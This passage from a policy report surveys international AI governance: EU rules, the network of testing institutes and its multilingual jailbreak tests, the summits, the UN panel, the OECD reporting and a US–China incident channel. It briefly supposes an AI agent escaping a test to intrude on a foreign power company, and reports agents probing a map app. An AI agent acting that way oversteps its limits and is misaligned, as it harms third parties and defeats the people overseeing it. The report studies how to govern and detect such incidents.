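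AI models suit this theory in some respects. A developer that tests a model for dangerous hacking skills to satisfy EU rules does not need to repeat the test for Canada. Protecting the weights only in Europe would also be ineffective, because a thief needs just one badly guarded copy. If EU rules make a company secure servers in Texas that hold the weights, its customers everywhere benefit.

The wording of EU rules already seems to be spreading beyond Europe. A safety framework from November 2025 on the website of the American evaluator METR (2025) marks the clauses that come from the Code or the Act. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, well before the Code existed, so the companies also influenced Brussels. California also requires a framework, which gives them another reason to keep one.

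Disclosure spreads beyond the EU less easily than testing does, because a company can send a confidential report to the AI Office and tell no other government. A company can also give European users stricter filters than everyone else, since filters are separate from the model's weights.

Large companies sometimes delay or withhold products in Europe. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones in 2024, citing competition law, and introduced them there the following spring. Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. Neither company was responding to the duties for systemic-risk models, so these cases are weak evidence about the effect of those duties.

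A company can also use the same tests and security in both markets but release a model later in Europe. Suppose a new model would earn €100 million a week in the United States and €50 million in Europe, and the European paperwork will take three weeks longer than the American launch preparations. Delaying the launch everywhere would forgo €450 million in early sales, while delaying it only in Europe would forgo €150 million, so the company would launch in the United States first.

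A three-week delay in Europe would matter much more for a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws than for most products. American banks and hospitals could start repairs first, while European ones would have to wait for the tool or rely on suppliers that already had it.

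## International networks, summits and scientific panels

The European Union can press American developers because it has a large market and a law that allows fines. Most countries have neither, so they look to international bodies for evidence, testing methods and warnings. None of these bodies can order a developer to hand over a model or report an incident. The table shows what each body contributes to the four functions.

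| Body | Convening | Standards | Disclosure | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Government testers | Guidance on test methods | None | Joint exercises |
| AI summits | Leaders and companies | Voluntary commitments | Promises to publish safety frameworks | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists | None | None | Review of existing evidence |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Scientists and all governments | None yet | None | Review of existing evidence |
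| OECD reporting framework | None | A common questionnaire | Voluntary company reports | None |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | None yet | Possible incident notices | None |

### The network of national institutes

The national institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as host and first chair. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network depends on the staff and models that its members' institutes can contribute.

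In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft document that calls the change a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

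The United States has stayed in the network. Its testing centre hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and NIST wrote afterwards that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's efforts. The network's first guide to good testing, completed in 2026, builds on a NIST publication. American testers can still help decide how everyone should test, but in June 2026 the White House told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

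### What the joint tests found

The network ran its first joint exercise just before the San Francisco meeting. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They measured its academic knowledge, its skill in several languages and its tendency to invent answers that a supplied text did not support. Small differences in method changed the results, as did the techniques hosts use to cut the cost of running a model. For example, if one host stored each weight with fewer digits than another, institutes using the two hosts would be testing slightly different models under the same name.

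All nine members other than the United States carried out the second exercise in early 2025. They tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also compared an AI model's grades for the answers with those of human reviewers and found that the AI grader's reliability also varied.

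A grader that is less accurate in some languages can distort or even reverse a safety comparison between them. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 20 per cent of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in ten in English and three in ten in Telugu, the measured rates will be 18 per cent for English and 14 per cent for Telugu, and the model will wrongly appear safer in Telugu.

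The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, again without the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The members used tasks from public benchmarks and concentrated on how to run the tests, so the results are little evidence of which model is safest. This was sensible after the first two exercises, since a ranking is of little use if a different prompt or grader could change it. But none of the three exercises tested a model before its release.

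The network met again in 2026, in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference. Its new guide for outside evaluators covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. The private auditors hired under the White House accord could use it as their common method, though the accord does not require this.

Members also published their own advice. Canada's institute argued that testers should tell the public why and how they ran a test, but withhold weapons-related data, hacking tasks and details of jailbreaks. France's institute advised testers with little money to first ask what decision a result would change, and then run cheap tests before expensive ones. This suits the smaller members, which cannot afford elaborate simulated networks like Britain's.

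### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Security dominated the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, especially those from hacking, biotechnology and loss of control. A smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies to test models before release.

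In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The Chinese developer Zhipu was one of the 16, though China's government did not join the ministers' statement. Leaders also agreed to create the network of institutes. The promise to publish frameworks has lasted best, because California and the EU have since made versions of it legally binding.

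At the AI Action Summit in February 2025, France paid more attention to investment, jobs and the environment. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text was vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

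India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 moved further towards economic development and wider access to AI. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration was easy to sign because it contained no binding commitments. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

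Over successive summits, more governments signed the declarations while the demands on developers shrank. The summits contributed most to security at Bletchley and Seoul, where fewer governments were involved and companies made specific promises. Ministers could still meet developers at the later summits, but the Paris and New Delhi declarations contained little that a minister could use against the theft of model weights.

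### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley, where governments asked for a shared review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. About 30 countries, together with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, name advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report reviews evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, without recommending particular policies. Britain pays for the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

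The United States backed the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026. Time magazine reported that American officials commented on drafts of the second edition and then declined to support the final text. It was published anyway because no government has a veto. White House officials who dislike a finding can now say that the United States never endorsed it, but hospitals and foreign ministries can still use the evidence.

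The UN has since created its own scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly agreed to both in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian uses of AI, excluding military hacking and autonomous weapons.

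The panel's members serve as individuals, and an independent review chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The overlap should keep the two reports from contradicting each other by accident, but it also makes each a less independent check on the other.

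The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the main difficulty the report describes for governments is that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. One of the report's seven subject areas covers both security and environmental effects. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel found more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, but that hardly anyone tests whether they work. The panel also found that many developing countries depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect or audit.

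The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after more than 1,500 written submissions, and gave every government an equal seat. Only governments put help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A country without testers can't easily separate the two, because it needs trained staff before it can check whether a model is secure.

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that the UN warns about a few companies' power while encouraging poorer countries to adopt those companies' products quickly. He also disputes that the panel can be purely scientific, since deciding what counts as a risk is partly political. Dependence on the companies' products affects security, because a government that has moved its hospitals onto one foreign model will find it hard to switch the model off when a tester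 discovers a flaw.

*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the panel to the network of institutes. The network has people who run tests, and the panel has members from every region and an audience of all 193 UN states. Kenya is the network's only African member, so most African governments take no part when the institutes agree on methods. A link would give them some influence over what the institutes measure, though it would not give the panel access to unreleased models.

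### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started collecting companies' reports on how they follow it. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including how they test for risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

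Standard questions let readers compare companies' answers and notice omissions. The process also carries little political risk for an American company, since the United States belongs to both the G7 and the OECD and no foreign regulator can punish it for its answers. But the OECD does not check the answers. A company can write that it strictly limits access to its model weights without showing that the limits would stop a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues compare this kind of self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework" and note that it has worked badly in other industries.

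The questionnaire is also no use in an emergency. It periodically collects descriptions of a company's procedures, but the victim of a runaway agent needs to be told about the incident the same day.

### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Days later, on 25 September, Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

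An American AI agent in a poorly contained test could get into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intruder from an American address and have no way to tell an accident from an attack. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that neither government has an established way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

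A telephone line would not be enough, because a real attacker would also claim it was an accident. The Chinese side would want evidence, such as the agent's logs and instructions. Those records could reveal how the developer tests its models and how good the agent is at hacking. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

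Triolo also thinks each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule in force. In the power company example, the developer might not notice the escape for days, and California's law would probably not require a report if nobody was hurt. The American official who answered the call from Beijing might know less than the caller. The official could still promise to ask the developers, which is better than silence during a crisis.

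Chinese companies may be no more forthcoming. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Khaleej Times (*Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026) that Chinese laboratories fear revealing anything that could harm their reputation abroad. In October, security researchers reported that a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent admitted "unintended web-browsing behavior" but denied deliberate targeting and said the activity came from tests of other companies' models.

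The two governments also have to decide which incidents require a notice. Triolo suggests any case in which an agent gets unauthorised access to systems in the other country. Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce frequent notices about minor intrusions, each embarrassing to a company, while a high one would leave officials with little practice before the first real emergency. Wallstreetcn's Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes agreeing first on grades of risk, then on what each side must report, how fast, and what happens if it fails to. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could start cooperating before Washington does.

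Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action by itself. No written statement from the talks included this. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place, or whether anyone has decided who will answer the calls.

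### The American argument against global governance

The Trump administration has repeatedly objected on principle to international control of AI, most recently at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology (quoted in VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements that need watching.

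The administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome rules, vague codes of conduct and cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and that Chinese companies have influenced some of these efforts. American diplomats told the General Assembly in February that the UN had gone beyond its mandate and competence by setting up the scientific panel. The administration also argues that central control by international bureaucracies would slow the adoption of AI and its benefits.

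The fear of losing a lead is behind this. Trump told CBS News in November that he does not mind guardrails but does not want them to put the country "in a deep second position". A worldwide limit on the largest models would bind American companies first, because they train most of those models. If China signed the same limit and secretly broke it, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. Nobody can yet reliably verify compliance with such a limit, so the worry is reasonable.

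The argument is much weaker against the bodies that exist. The UN panel writes reports and the network compares test methods, and neither can delay an American release. The administration seems to recognise this, since it kept its seat in the network and accepted the New Delhi declaration. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report that Mint repeats. His administration appears to prefer deals it can negotiate directly with one other power to forums in which every country has a vote.

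### Pooled testing and its limits

Middle-sized countries have reasons to work together whatever the US government does. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to do so, and said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The Australian parliamentary committee suggested one way to cooperate: foreign developers could satisfy a testing requirement through the network, so that several countries could accept a single test in place of their own.

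Pooling the work of building tests would save a lot of effort. Britain's institute spent five months building its hardest simulated network for hacking tests. If ten countries each built something similar, they would spend fifty team-months on tools that one team could supply to all of them. But sharing one test would reduce variety. A mistake in it would mislead all ten countries, and a developer that obtained the questions could prepare for every country at once. A few institutes with different specialities might be better than a single joint centre.

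Governments also have more bargaining power when they act together. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year in each of ten countries and thinks that early outside testing would cost it $300 million in delays, staff time and the risk of leaks. If one country made testing a condition of sale, the developer would give up that market. If seven did so together, it would agree to the tests rather than lose $350 million. But each of the ten would do best by staying out of the agreement, buying the new model immediately and reading the others' published results. If four did so, the other six would have no leverage, because their markets together would be worth no more to the developer than the $300 million cost of testing.

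Even committed members of the network would have trouble sharing what they learned. Each institute gets models under its own agreement with the developer, so Britain cannot simply pass an unreleased model to Kenya or Japan. Classified information is even harder to share. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, but the network's other six members are outside that arrangement. If a test relied on secret knowledge of weapons, those six might have to trust a result that only the other four could examine in full.

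Negotiating a text among many governments is slow and tends to weaken it. The AI Safety Report avoids this by giving its writers the final say over its content, and the UN panel can publish its findings even though the United States voted against its membership. Testing methods are also easier to agree on than limits on what companies may build. Funding is a greater weakness, because Britain both coordinates the network and pays for the AI Safety Report, so a single British budget cut could damage both.

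The White House could also defeat the coalition, even if no member left, by restricting exports of the model, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The ten countries in the example could still test models already on sale and downloadable ones. To test the most capable models before release, they would need either US permission to test American ones or a frontier developer of their own.
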